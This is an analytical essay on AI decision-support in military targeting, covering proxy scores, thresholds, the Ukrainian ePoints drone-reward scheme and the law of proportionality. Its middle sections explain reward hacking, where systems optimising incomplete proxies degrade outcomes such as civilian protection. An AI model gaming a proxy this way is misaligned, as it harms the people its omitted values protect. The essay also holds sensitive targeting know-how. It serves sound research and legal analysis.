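# Objectives and Indirect Effects in AI-Assisted Military Targeting

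## How targeting software turns a war aim into a score

Targeting means choosing whom or what to attack in a war, ranking the choices, and matching each one with a weapon or other means. Armies have used computers for parts of this work for decades. Newer software learns from large stores of records and then scores people, buildings and moments for attack. Israel's Lavender and Gospel and the American Maven Smart System are the best-known examples. Officially, a person still decides on each strike, but that person usually starts from a list, and other people have already decided what puts a name at the top of it.

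A computer can seldom measure an army's aim directly. Planners have to turn an aim such as "stop the rocket fire from this district" into a number that software can calculate for each person or building. That number is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what the army wants. Suppose planners believe the rockets will stop if the launch crews lose their commanders. They have movement and call records for everyone in the district, and they already know a few dozen commanders by name. The software scores each person by how closely their records resemble those of the known commanders. Planners who use this score are guessing that killing commanders will reduce the rocket fire, that commanders have recognisable habits, and that the commanders they don't know about resemble the ones they do. A brother-in-law who drives a commander to work may score as high as the commander, because their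 phones are in use at the same times and in the same places.

### Decision-support systems and their data

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets for the people who decide on attacks. Older systems follow fixed rules, so the same inputs always give the same answer. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems infer patterns from data, and it is often hard to trace how they got from input to output. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) separates systems that process intelligence, for instance by picking out vehicles in a satellite image, from systems that nominate targets, since an objection to one may not hold for the other. A single product can do both and more. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and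 Probasco, 2026) lists six functions, from taking in data to drafting and sending the orders that carry out a decision.

The word "support" can mislead, and Nadibaidze and colleagues use it cautiously because such a system may reduce the human role in a decision instead of strengthening it. For example, a ranked list frames the choice before anyone reads it.

Pattern-of-life analysis infers the routine of a person or place from records of movement, calls and images. If a phone is at one address most nights and leaves at seven, an analyst concludes that its owner lives there and can guess when the owner will be home. The practice is older than machine learning. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the common targeting doctrine of the US armed forces, recounts an operation in the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan in September 2003. Analysts combined intercepts, human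 sources and imagery until they had "an exploitable pattern", and a gunship then killed eight people whom the doctrine describes as enemy personnel.

Relational data are records of who is linked to whom, such as calls, shared chat groups, addresses and journeys. Two phones that travel in the same car every Friday are linked in such data, whether their owners are comrades, cousins, or a passenger and a taxi driver. An associate is anyone with this kind of link to a suspect, whether or not that person is a fighter. Under American doctrine, analysts should establish which people a target needs in order to function and the nature of each connection. The nature of a connection is harder to establish, because a call log gives the time and length of a call but rarely the reason for it.

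### The targeting cycle

The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide targeting into six phases, which may overlap, and the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) still covers the same six. In the first phase, a commander sets out what the operation should achieve, which kinds of target matter most, and how the staff will know whether the plan is working. The staff use measures of performance to check whether a task was done (did the bomb hit the bridge?) and measures of effectiveness to check whether it had the desired result (did supplies stop crossing the river?). Software plays little part in this phase, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco leave it out of their study as strategic planning. However, the measures people choose here determine much of what the software will count later.

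Analysts then look for candidate targets by treating the enemy as a system and breaking it into components and finally into single targets. An air-defence network, for example, becomes radars, missile sites, fuel stores and crews. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same method to insurgencies, whose components may include leaders, armed and political wings, money, and "the active or passive support of the population". Including popular support puts civilians' attitudes among the things that a planner may try to change, by aid and broadcasts as well as by force, but it does not make a supporter a lawful target. Software is used most heavily at this stage, to recognise objects in images, search intercepted messages, join records from different sources and propose names. It can also prevent mistakes. American staffs have lately built their air target lists in spreadsheets and slides that can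 end up differing between headquarters. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that a shared platform would remove these version errors, which can kill civilians or friendly troops.

Checking a candidate target involves vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind it, and validation, which tests whether an attack would comply with the commander's guidance and the law. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, lists questions for validators, including how the attack may affect public opinion, what collateral damage it risks, and what would happen if the target were left alone. In joint doctrine, vetting is optional because the intelligence agencies could not examine every candidate, and their findings do not bind the commander. Software can gather the relevant records for the analyst, but the check adds little if the analyst consults only the records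 the software used to nominate the target. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that time pressure makes independent verification difficult.

Specialists next match each target with a weapon and estimate the incidental harm, meaning the civilian death, injury or damage that an attacker expects but does not aim to cause. Armies call this collateral damage. Quantitative models have long supplied part of the estimate. Under the American procedure, a high enough estimate sends the decision up to the Secretary of Defense or the President, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out a decision reached "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". Rosen and Anderson-Samways use an invented case to show how software could change this step. A target is about to move, so an analyst asks for new options that use only the aircraft already overhead. Within moments, the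 system offers a munition with a larger blast radius and a new casualty estimate. The officers still make the choice, but they use the option and estimate supplied by the software to weigh the greater danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

A commander approves, changes or rejects the prioritised list, and staff assign aircraft and write the orders. A planned American air strike takes about 72 hours from guidance to execution. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think the kind of software parcel companies use for deliveries could shorten that considerably.

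Many targets appear too late for the planned cycle, so operations centres handle them in a faster sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess). The same general standards of evidence apply, but the centres often have less detail about the target. In this sequence, software can raise an alert when a condition set by a user is met. Wood and colleagues report this feature from the marketing of one Palantir product. Once a human has approved the strike, Maven can send the target's details and the order to fire directly to artillery units.

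In the assessment phase, analysts ask whether the weapon worked, what it damaged and whether to strike again, and their answers shape the next target list. Language models could help them read mission reports faster. Commanders also look to this phase for signs of progress towards their aim. Joint doctrine includes any count of civilian harm in the phase but leaves out other higher-order effects, so the information that comes back quickly is mostly about the target. It takes longer to find out whether the rockets have stopped or the neighbours have taken up arms.

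### Four places where an objective can sit

"Objective" has several meanings in this field. A commander's objective is a goal. In law, a military objective is an object that an army may attack because it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. For software or its users, the objective is whatever they are set to increase. A high score does not make a house a military objective, and destroying a lawful target may do nothing for the commander's goal.

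In this last sense, an objective can be built into the label that a model learns to predict, the threshold, the ranking, or the quotas and praise that staff receive. The labels come first. If the examples mark each known commander with a 1 and everyone else with a 0, training rewards correct guesses about who belongs with the commanders. If they mark the hours when a suspect was at home, the same technique predicts when he will be at home. Mistakes in the examples carry over, so if analysts have marked drivers as commanders, the model will identify more drivers as commanders.

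The threshold is the score above which a person or place counts as a possible target. In a hypothetical district of 100,000 adults, 1,000 are fighters. One threshold catches 800 of the fighters and wrongly includes 1% of everybody else, so the list holds 800 fighters and 990 others. Someone who wants a longer list can lower the threshold without changing the model. If the lower threshold catches 900 fighters and 3% of everybody else, the list holds 900 fighters and 2,970 others.

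Ranking matters when there are more names than weapons, or more than analysts have time to check. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a "cut line" across the draft list, and the available forces will probably reach the targets above it. A staff could order the names by seniority, certainty, ease of attack or fewest civilians nearby, and each order puts different people above the line. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that developers might accidentally reward the wrong thing, so that a system learns to rank minor, easily confirmed targets above important ones. They base this warning on failures that researchers have seen in experiments, and do not report a case from a war. If the easiest man to confirm is one asleep at his family's address, such a ranking could put his family in greater danger.

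Rewards for staff can override all of this. Officers who are praised for targets per day have a reason to lower the threshold and rush the checks, whatever the model learned to predict. The U.S. Air Force uses the term "target servicing" for targeting that merely matches available resources to targets and has lost its connection to the commander's objectives. *It's the Effect, Stupid*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, found the same concern about "blindly servicing a list of targets" in earlier Air Force doctrine. An investigator could find the label and perhaps the ranking in the source code, but would need emails, briefings and promotion records to find the quota.

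### Direct and indirect effects

American doctrine calls the immediate, first-order consequences of an attack its direct effects, such as the collapse of a bridge or the death of a commander. Indirect effects are delayed or displaced consequences caused through an intermediate event or mechanism, and they may be physical or behavioural. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a captured courier, whose loss may weaken the enemy's system of command. Indirect effects can also involve several steps, as when repeated strikes kill many fighters, the survivors lose heart, and units eventually surrender. Every step after the deaths depends on what people think and feel.

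Joint doctrine classes collateral damage as a second-order effect that planners should predict and limit. But the intermediate harm that leads to an indirect effect could, in principle, fall on anyone, including civilians. A planner who believes that a frightened population will turn on its leaders could treat destroying homes as a way to change the leaders' conduct. Definitions of a target differ in how much room they leave for this reasoning. NATO's *AJP-3.9* defines a target by the psychological or physical effects that an attacker can create, including effects on attitudes and behaviour, whereas the American definition is based on the function that the target performs for the enemy. The difference is smaller than it looks, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff also count psychological significance towards a target's value, citing the birthplace of a political or religious leader. The rules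 that protect civilians still apply under both definitions, and many psychological effects can be achieved without violence.

These arrows are guesses about other people's minds, and militaries have guessed wrong. In its own doctrine, as described by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force says the United States failed to detect the "implacability" of Hanoi's leaders during the Vietnam War. It also says that bombing a bridge may slow an enemy force and enrage local citizens at the same time.

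Indirect effects are also hard to count. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that months may pass before anyone can tell whether an effect has occurred, but say this difficulty should not be the main reason for preferring direct effects. They add that an attack can strike the right target at the right time and still not achieve its objective. Software probably adds to the temptation to prefer direct effects, because a crater, unlike a change of mind, is visible the same day.

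### The people near a target

Take the rocket commander again, and his sister's family, whose flat he visits on most evenings. The family can enter the calculation in four ways:

1. As evidence about themselves. The brother-in-law's phone is often beside the commander's, so his own score rises and he may become a target.
2. As a way to locate someone else. The army has lost track of the commander but not of his sister, and it watches her phone and her front door.
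3. As a means of pressure. The army attacks the flat, or threatens to, because it expects the family's suffering to change what the commander or his organisation does.
4. As incidental casualties. The army aims at the commander, expects the family to be with him, and enters them in the estimate of harm.

One family can fill all four roles in a week, and a single record, such as the sister's address, can be used in each. But the roles belong to different parts of the targeting cycle and leave different traces. Using relatives as evidence shows up in a model's inputs and labels, and using them to locate a suspect shows up in what triggers an alert. Using them for pressure shows up, if anywhere, in the aim and in the reasons for choosing a target. Incidental casualties should appear in the estimate before the strike and the count after it. When an army uses relatives to find a man, they are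 also likely to be beside him when the bomb falls, so the second role often leads to the fourth without anyone intending to harm them.

The score of a possible strike can be written as *S* = *V* − *λH*, where *V* is its expected military value, *H* is the expected harm to civilians, and *λ* is the weight given to that harm. If *λ* is positive, expected harm lowers the score. If *λ* is zero, harm has no effect, so two strikes of equal military value get equal scores even if one of them would kill a family. If *λ* is negative, harm raises the score, so the deadlier of two strikes with equal military value scores higher.

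A system indifferent to harm may still choose the deadlier strike repeatedly, because people are easy to find at home. But if there is an equally good chance of hitting the commander alone on an empty road, the indifferent system scores the two strikes equally, while a system that rewards harm still scores the strike on the flat higher.

The *V* in the formula may itself include harm. Suppose that planners count "pressure on the leadership" as military value and measure it by the number of families who flee. Then *λ* can be zero while the total score still rises whenever the destruction of a home makes a family flee, and the code need not mention hurting anyone. Outsiders can rarely run the comparison with the empty road, so they have to rely on what officials and soldiers say about their aims, and on the places and times an army chose when it had alternatives.

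## What a score rewards when it leaves out civilian harm

Suppose an officer has one evening to attack the rocket commander and can choose between two strikes. Option A, on the road, has a 0.5 probability of success and no expected civilian deaths. Option B, on the sister's flat, has a 0.8 probability of success and five expected civilian deaths. A score that counts only success ranks B higher.

A score that ignores civilian harm can favour striking a commander at a family's flat because he is easier to find there, even if nobody wishes the family harm. Leaving civilians out of a score is therefore most dangerous where the conditions that make a strike likely to succeed also put civilians near the target.

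If a successful strike is worth 1 and the score subtracts a penalty *p* for each expected civilian death (the *λ* of the earlier formula), B scores 0.8 − 5*p* and A still scores 0.5, so B wins only if *p* is below 0.06. An officer who still prefers B is treating one success as worth more than about 17 civilian lives. The arithmetic doesn't determine what *p* should be, and many people would object to any such exchange rate. But leaving out the penalty also sets a rate, because it is the same as setting *p* to zero.

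A casualty ceiling, the limit that some armies set on expected civilian deaths, only excludes options that exceed it. A ceiling of five permits B, and B's five expected deaths then have no effect on the choice. If an option C succeeds with probability 0.79 and has no expected deaths, the ceiling allows both, and B scores higher because it is one percentage point more likely to succeed. Any penalty above 0.002 per expected death would reverse that choice. A ceiling of four would also reverse it, but only because B happens to exceed that limit.

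### When more optimisation makes things worse

Computer scientists have studied this problem in general form, mostly without war in mind. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who can change the world only through a robot. The person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and the person's utility *U* rises with each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot's score covers only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*, and the robot keeps raising that score as far as it can.

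Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. Resources are limited, which the example represents by capping the sum of the four numbers' squares at 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a utility of 20. A system that scores only revenue and engagement gets its highest score with about 7.1 of each and nothing for the other two, which lowers utility to about 14.1. In a step-by-step plot of the process, utility rises at first, levels off and then drops below its starting point. The same thing happens whichever two attributes are in the score.

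They prove that this decline is unavoidable under two conditions. The first is that states of the world far enough in any direction are either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level *u*, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* is compact, meaning closed and bounded.) Diminishing returns and rising costs, with some technical assumptions, are enough to satisfy this condition. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage. If both conditions hold, a robot that fully optimises any fixed, incomplete score eventually pushes utility below any given level.

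In a targeting office, the shared resource could be analysts' time. Suppose the office divides 100 hours a day between finding targets and checking who is inside them, and its score counts targets found. Moving the first few hours out of checking may do little harm, since some checks duplicate others, but the last few hours moved might have revealed a family in the building. The extra targets also become less valuable, because the analysts found the important commanders early, yet each one still raises the score.

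This theorem applies to a simplified world, and it doesn't establish when raising the score starts to work against the aim. A war may end before that happens. There is also no trade-off when raising the score doesn't conflict with protecting civilians, as when a better camera makes a strike more accurate and also shows that there are children in the yard.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in the score is then a gain in utility, but someone has to work out how to protect a long and partly unknown list of things. The second is for the person to revise the score at regular intervals so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. This can guarantee improvement only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. If the robot might be wasteful, the only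 safe course in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

### How demanding a safe proxy is

A score might leave things out and still never mislead. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when that is possible. Reward hacking is their name for what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor results by the true measure. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true value. Let *J*₁ be the expected proxy reward and *J*₂ the expected true reward of a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The pair is hackable if there are two policies *π* and *π*′ for which

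*J*₁(*π*) < *J*₁(*π*′) and *J*₂(*π*) > *J*₂(*π*′).

Options A and B fit this definition for anyone whose own *p* is above 0.06, because the score ranks B higher and the person prefers A.

A score can leave some things out without causing harm. Skalse and colleagues describe a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms of equal importance. If its reward covers the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, a plan with a higher reward is never worse for the owner. If the reward covers only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms. Roughly, an omission is harmless if the omitted things together don't outweigh any single thing the score includes. By that standard, a targeting score could safely leave out civilian harm only if that harm never outweighed the smallest success the score counts.

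Even this limited safety depends on the robot choosing among a fixed list of plans with certain outcomes, and a strike's outcome is uncertain. Suppose killing only the commander has a true value of 1, holding fire 0, and missing him but killing a family −1. A score that counts dead commanders gives these outcomes 1, 0 and 0. It treats the last two as equal, but it never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. Now suppose a strike has a 20% chance of killing only the commander and an 80% chance of missing him and killing a family. Its expected score is 0.2, higher than the 0 for holding fire, but its expected true value is −0.6.

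Skalse and colleagues generalise this in their main result. When all policies are allowed, including those that leave some choices to chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy just as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies alike. This holds even among only the policies that score nearly as high as possible. If the policies are limited to a finite list, however, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither a copy of the true reward nor a constant. One practical lesson is to restrict the available policies as well as improve the score.

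Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is strict. One badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no realistic search would find the pair. They stress that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking. They cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues optimised flawed proxies in nine settings and saw hacking in five.

Later work has sought a more practical definition of reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, starts from a base policy, such as the way people typically drive. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts a version of this test and proves that faulty rewards corrected by its own method pass it.

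For an army, the base policy could be how its officers chose strikes before they had the software. The number of strikes may have tracked progress well then, partly because officers turned down bad ones. Once staff pursue the number for its own sake, it can stop tracking progress.

### Ukraine's points for drone units

Armies rarely publish what they reward, but Ukraine is a partial exception. Since August 2024 its government has run a scheme called Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints, under which units earn points for hitting Russian soldiers and equipment. They exchange the points for drones and other gear in an online shop, Brave1 Market. People choose and attack the targets, so the scheme provides evidence about how a score affects people, not about targeting software. Units ordered $1 billion of equipment in the shop's first year, according to *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military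 units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026).

The government keeps the exact values secret (The Washington Post, *Ukraine turns war into a video game*, 2026), but officials and soldiers have disclosed many of them. *Ukraine has gamified its war effort* (Barker, 2025) has the fullest list in the press.

| Result | Latest reported value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier killed / wounded | 12 / 8 points | Barker |
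| Drone pilot killed / wounded | 25 / 15 points | Barker |
| Soldier captured with a drone's help | 120 points | Barker |
| Tank destroyed / damaged | 40 / 20 points | Barker |
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | up to 70 points | Barker |
| Jet-powered Geran-4 or Geran-5 drone shot down | five times an ordinary Shahed-type drone | Laichter |

The defence ministry announced the rate for jet drones on December 4, 2026. In April it had set the reward for killing a drone pilot at twice the reward for killing an infantryman, close to the ratio Barker had reported. The reasoning was about indirect effects. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators* explains that a drone never flies if its operator dies before the launch.

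To claim points, a unit must send in at least two videos. The Washington Post describes a typical pair, one from the attacking drone until its picture cuts out and another from a surveillance drone showing the soldier's body. Analysts in Kyiv check the time stamps, decide whether the target counts as hit or destroyed, and credit the unit. In the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, one team says it goes through thousands of hits a day.

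Mykhailo Fedorov, who helped devise the scheme and is now defence minister, told the BBC that he can see soldiers' motivation shift when the point values change. His main example is the reward for killing a soldier, which the government raised from 2 points to 6 and then to 12. Fedorov said that raising the reward had "paid off". (Barker dates the last increase to May 2025, but the BBC still reported 6 points that July, and Laichter puts a doubling in September.) The Independent reported that participating units killed or wounded 18,000 Russians in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024. Fedorov told The Kyiv Independent that more than 35,300 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded in March 2026.

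These numbers are weak evidence that the points changed what drone pilots hit. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who runs the agency behind the scheme, told The Washington Post that Russia had pulled its vehicles back and was sending small groups of infantry forward instead. Drone pilots would have met more soldiers and fewer tanks however the points were set. Few formations outside the scheme are left for comparison, since UNITED24 Media reports that about 95% of drone-operating formations had joined by mid-2025.

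Soldiers' own accounts are better evidence, though there are few of them. Soldiers told Barker that some infantry units set up drone teams to earn points. One soldier complained to the BBC that units spent too much time claiming each other's hits, and would attack a disabled vehicle again for the extra points. The second hit is a small, clear case of reward hacking, because it raises the score and uses up a drone while the Russian army loses nothing more. But a drone commander with the call sign Stun told Barker that his team, though it argued with others over who had hit what, went where it was needed and did not chase points.

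Some useful work earns no points. A pilot called Red told Barker that his team had lined up to attack an armoured vehicle when another team hit it first, so Red's team got no points. They then burned a log raft that the vehicle was towing, which Russian troops could have used to cross a river, even though there are "no points for rafts", as Red put it. This is a reason not to assume that soldiers do only what earns points, although the team turned to the raft only after losing the chance to hit the vehicle.

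The values reported by Barker, Laichter and the BBC include no deduction for harming civilians, although the secret part of the table could contain one. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Updated e-Points system* announces rewards for snipers and air-defence crews and a bonus for new methods, but does not mention civilians. Since crews earn points for verified results, a crew that calls off an attack because a farmer has walked into view presumably earns none.

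The reward for prisoners shows that a points table can favour restraint. A unit earns ten times as many points for capturing a soldier as for killing one, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners for its own captured soldiers. A government could also use the score to protect civilians, for instance by deducting points for reckless strikes, though units would then have a reason to hide the footage.

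Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski, two US Army lawyers, argue in Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025) that requiring video encourages lawful conduct because it leaves a record that investigators can examine. They concede that a unit might withhold video of a questionable attack, or strike on incomplete intelligence to get new equipment sooner. They expect the shortage of munitions to discourage hasty strikes, but a successful strike earns more munitions, which weakens that argument. At the prices Barker quotes, the 12 points for one dead soldier buy nine basic attack drones. Ronald Alcala, a law professor at West Point, concludes in Lieber Institute's *Gamifying War* (2026) that the scheme does not appear to break the law of armed conflict, but he worries about how rewards could influence soldiers in cases of doubt.

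None of these accounts describes a civilian death that the points caused. They support the narrower claim that some units respond to a score in ways its designers did not want, even when the designers revise it often. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend frequent revision as the remedy, and the Ukrainian government has used it to keep up with jet drones, infiltration tactics and drone pilots. Revision works only for what the people revising the score watch and care about, and the reported changes all concern the enemy or new ways of fighting.

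### Whether a classifier optimises anything

One objection is that most targeting software does not optimise in the way these theories assume. A classifier takes a person's records and outputs a number. It doesn't plan a strike, try out alternatives or learn that a flat is easier to hit than a road. Developers do optimise it during training, but for correct predictions, and it could be perfectly accurate even if nobody ever ordered an attack.

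The objection holds for the classifier alone. But Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" for any search that produces a series of candidate policies and tends to move towards those with a higher proxy reward. The search need not find the best policy, and a group of people can carry it out. For example, two shifts in a targeting office might use the same classifier. The day shift spends twenty minutes checking each name and approves 20 targets, while the night shift spends two minutes and approves 90. The commander praises the night shift and tells the day shift to copy it. A month later someone suggests a lower threshold, and the office keeps it after the number of approvals rises again. The model's code hasn't changed, but the office has moved step by step towards policies that approve more targets.

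Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory has roots in this kind of case. They borrow from economics the problem of a principal who hires an agent under a contract that cannot cover everything, and in the original problem both are human. Skalse and colleagues likewise include an example that involved no algorithm, in which universities rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective.

However, people are weaker optimisers than the robot in the theorems. They get tired, they know things that are not in the score, and they may refuse an order or burn a raft when doing so adds nothing to the score. The theorems therefore cannot predict how far a real office will drift. That depends largely on how hard its commanders push for a higher score, and on whether anyone in the office has the time and authority to reject a target. Software that proposes whole strikes and learns from their scores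 would fit the theory more closely, because it would search for high-scoring strikes itself.

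## What the law of proportionality counts and what it excludes

The law of armed conflict requires officers to weigh civilian deaths, even if their software gives those deaths no weight. Some attacks are unlawful whatever they might gain. In all others, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The law assigns no numerical value to a civilian life, and lawyers disagree about whether several factors should count.

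### The treaty and the states outside it

Most of the written rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, which supplements the Geneva Conventions and is published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopaedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and Israel is not a party.

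States outside the treaty must still follow customary law, the rules that arise from what states generally do because they believe the law requires it. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, found that proportionality is such a rule, both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups. Human Rights Watch's *Applicable Legal Standards* applies the Protocol's ban on indiscriminate attacks to Israel as customary law. Other articles are less settled as customary law.

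| Article | Rule | Status outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | Distinguish civilians from combatants, and direct operations only against military objectives | Custom |
| 50(1) | In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian | Disputed |
| 51(2) | Do not attack civilians, or use or threaten violence mainly to terrorise them | Custom |
| 51(3) | Civilians lose protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities | Custom in principle, but the US rejects the exact wording |
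| 51(5)(b) | Do not launch an attack if the expected incidental harm is excessive | Custom |
| 52(2) | Attack only objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose loss offers a definite military advantage | Custom, though the US includes objects that sustain a war effort, such as oil exports |
| 57 | Take constant care, verify targets, minimise incidental harm, and cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Custom in its main duties |

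The United States long rejected the rule that a person whose status is in doubt must be presumed a civilian. In 2015, the Department of Defense wrote that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists", in a passage reprinted in the Articles of War series *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). It reversed that position in July 2023. In another post in that series, one lawyer objected that targeting almost always involves some doubt, and that advisers now had to apply a presumption without knowing how much certainty would overcome it.

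Scoring software attaches a number to this doubt. On the hypothetical list of 800 fighters and 990 other people, a name picked at random has about a 45% chance of belonging to a fighter. On the longer list, which uses a lower threshold, the chance is about 23%. An army that attacked on the score alone would be treating everyone on either list as a fighter, though most were not. Article 57 therefore matters as much as the presumption, because it requires planners to do everything feasible to verify each target. Many states, Israel among them, take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

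Article 57 also affects the choice between attacking the rocket commander on the road and at his sister's flat. Planners must take feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and choosing a better time or place is a common one. If the road offers a 79% chance of success with no expected deaths, and the flat offers 80% with five, an officer would struggle to defend choosing the flat. If the chance on the road is only 50%, the officer has a real military reason to prefer the flat, and lawyers could disagree about whether waiting is feasible. Even then, the strike on the flat is lawful only if five deaths are not excessive. According to the ICRC's report of an expert meeting, incidental harm can be lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect excessive harm.

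### Proportionality, term by term

Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the civilian harm it may be expected to cause would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

"Expected" means that officers must judge proportionality before the strike. The Cyber Law Toolkit, a reference work for lawyers, adds that nobody should assess it with hindsight. A strike may be lawful even if it kills a family whose presence no reasonable officer could have foreseen. But an officer who expects to kill 20 civilians for a trivial gain breaks the rule even if the building turns out to be empty. Gillard (2018) explains in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* that an attacker must use all the information it has or could reasonably obtain. If analysts locate a commander by watching his sister's phone, they have good evidence that she is at home too, and they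 must include her in the estimate of civilian harm even if they were only watching her to find him.

Unlikely harm also counts, but it carries less weight. Gillard separates whether an attacker could foresee a kind of harm from how probable it was, and uses the probability only to set the harm's weight. Military advantage is also weighted by probability, so a 50% chance of killing a commander carries less weight than a 100% chance.

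Harm is "incidental" when it results from an attack on a military objective. An attack aimed at civilians is unlawful whatever military advantage it might bring. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, judges at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered the shelling of about 200 people at a football match in a car park. Witnesses' estimates of the share who were soldiers ranged from 20% to 50%. The trial judges called the expected harm excessive. Gillard thinks they should not have considered whether it was excessive, because they had also found no sign that the attackers knew soldiers were there. Sari finds in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* that scholars have paid surprisingly little attention to what counts as incidental harm.

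The proportionality assessment covers civilian deaths, injuries to civilians and damage to civilian objects. Injury includes disease, and Gillard sees no reason in principle to exclude mental harm, though it is hard to measure. Displacement does not count separately, but it is a reason to give more weight to the destruction of a home than to that of an office. An estimate of deaths alone therefore omits part of what the officer has to consider.

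"Excessive" is the least definite term. The ICRC's first draft used "proportionate", which some states would not accept. The final text does not require a large imbalance. The statute of the International Criminal Court sets a higher bar for prosecution, requiring harm that is "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" advantage. According to an article in JUSTICE, Israel and the United States treat the statute's definitions of crimes as accurate statements of the law, although neither is a party. Gillard points out that the definition of the crime does not change the underlying rule, so an attack can break the rule without being a war crime.

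Military manuals mostly give easy examples. Bombing a lone fuel tanker in a crowded city would be excessive, but bombing an ammunition depot beside a farmer ploughing a field would not. Israel's High Court said that shooting a sniper on his porch is proportionate even if a neighbour is hit, but bombing his building from the air and harming scores of residents is not. Most disputed strikes fall between such examples, and courts have given little guidance on them. In 2010, German prosecutors concluded that bombing two fuel tankers stolen by the Taliban in Afghanistan would not have been disproportionate even if the attackers had expected to kill several dozen civilians. A year later, trial judges at the Yugoslav tribunal found it excessive to fire twelve shells from about 25 kilometres away at a flat where a political leader might be staying. The appeal judges rejected that finding, partly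 because the trial judges had not properly assessed the military advantage.

A "concrete and direct" advantage must be identifiable and must result from the attack. A planner cannot count the hope that a commander's death will one day end the rocket fire. But the planner need not assess each bomb separately. If destroying one anti-aircraft site is useful only when the others are destroyed too, Gillard would weigh the advantage of the whole set of attacks against the civilian harm from all of them.

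Judges in another Yugoslav case went further and suggested that a series of borderline attacks might become unlawful because of their combined effect on civilians. Few lawyers have accepted this. Gillard objects that it would make individually lawful attacks unlawful together, and says that repeated high harm should instead raise the question of whether the attacker took proper precautions. The disagreement matters more when software can supply hundreds of targets, because an office could approve each attack just inside the limit and no single assessment would include the total harm to civilians.

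### Morale, power cuts and other indirect effects

The advantage also has to be military. Gillard excludes political and economic benefits, as well as weakening the morale of civilians under the enemy's control. In the earlier formula, *S* = *V* − *λH*, a planner must not raise *V* because a family's suffering is likely to put pressure on the commander.

NATO's bombing of Serbian state television in Belgrade in 1999 tested this limit. A committee advising the Yugoslav tribunal's prosecutor estimated that the attack killed between 10 and 17 people. It accepted that disrupting military communications was a legitimate aim, but doubted that demoralising the population or reducing support for the government could offer a concrete and direct military advantage. Soon afterwards Charles Dunlap, a US Air Force lawyer, argued that air forces should threaten the property and way of life of hostile societies.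 He presented this as a change to the law, acknowledging that the existing rules prohibited attacks on such property.

Some advantages are harder to classify as military or political. In 2010 North Korea shelled a South Korean island with a military base on it. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court considered the likely military advantage to be reasserting control over nearby waters and demonstrating military power, which looks at least partly political. A manual on air warfare written by international experts excludes advantages that are "solely" political, psychological or economic, so an attack with mixed benefits can still have a military one. The sound approach is to count only the military part. Destroying a headquarters may stop orders from reaching the front and also frighten the city's residents, but only the loss of orders should be weighed against the expected civilian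 harm.

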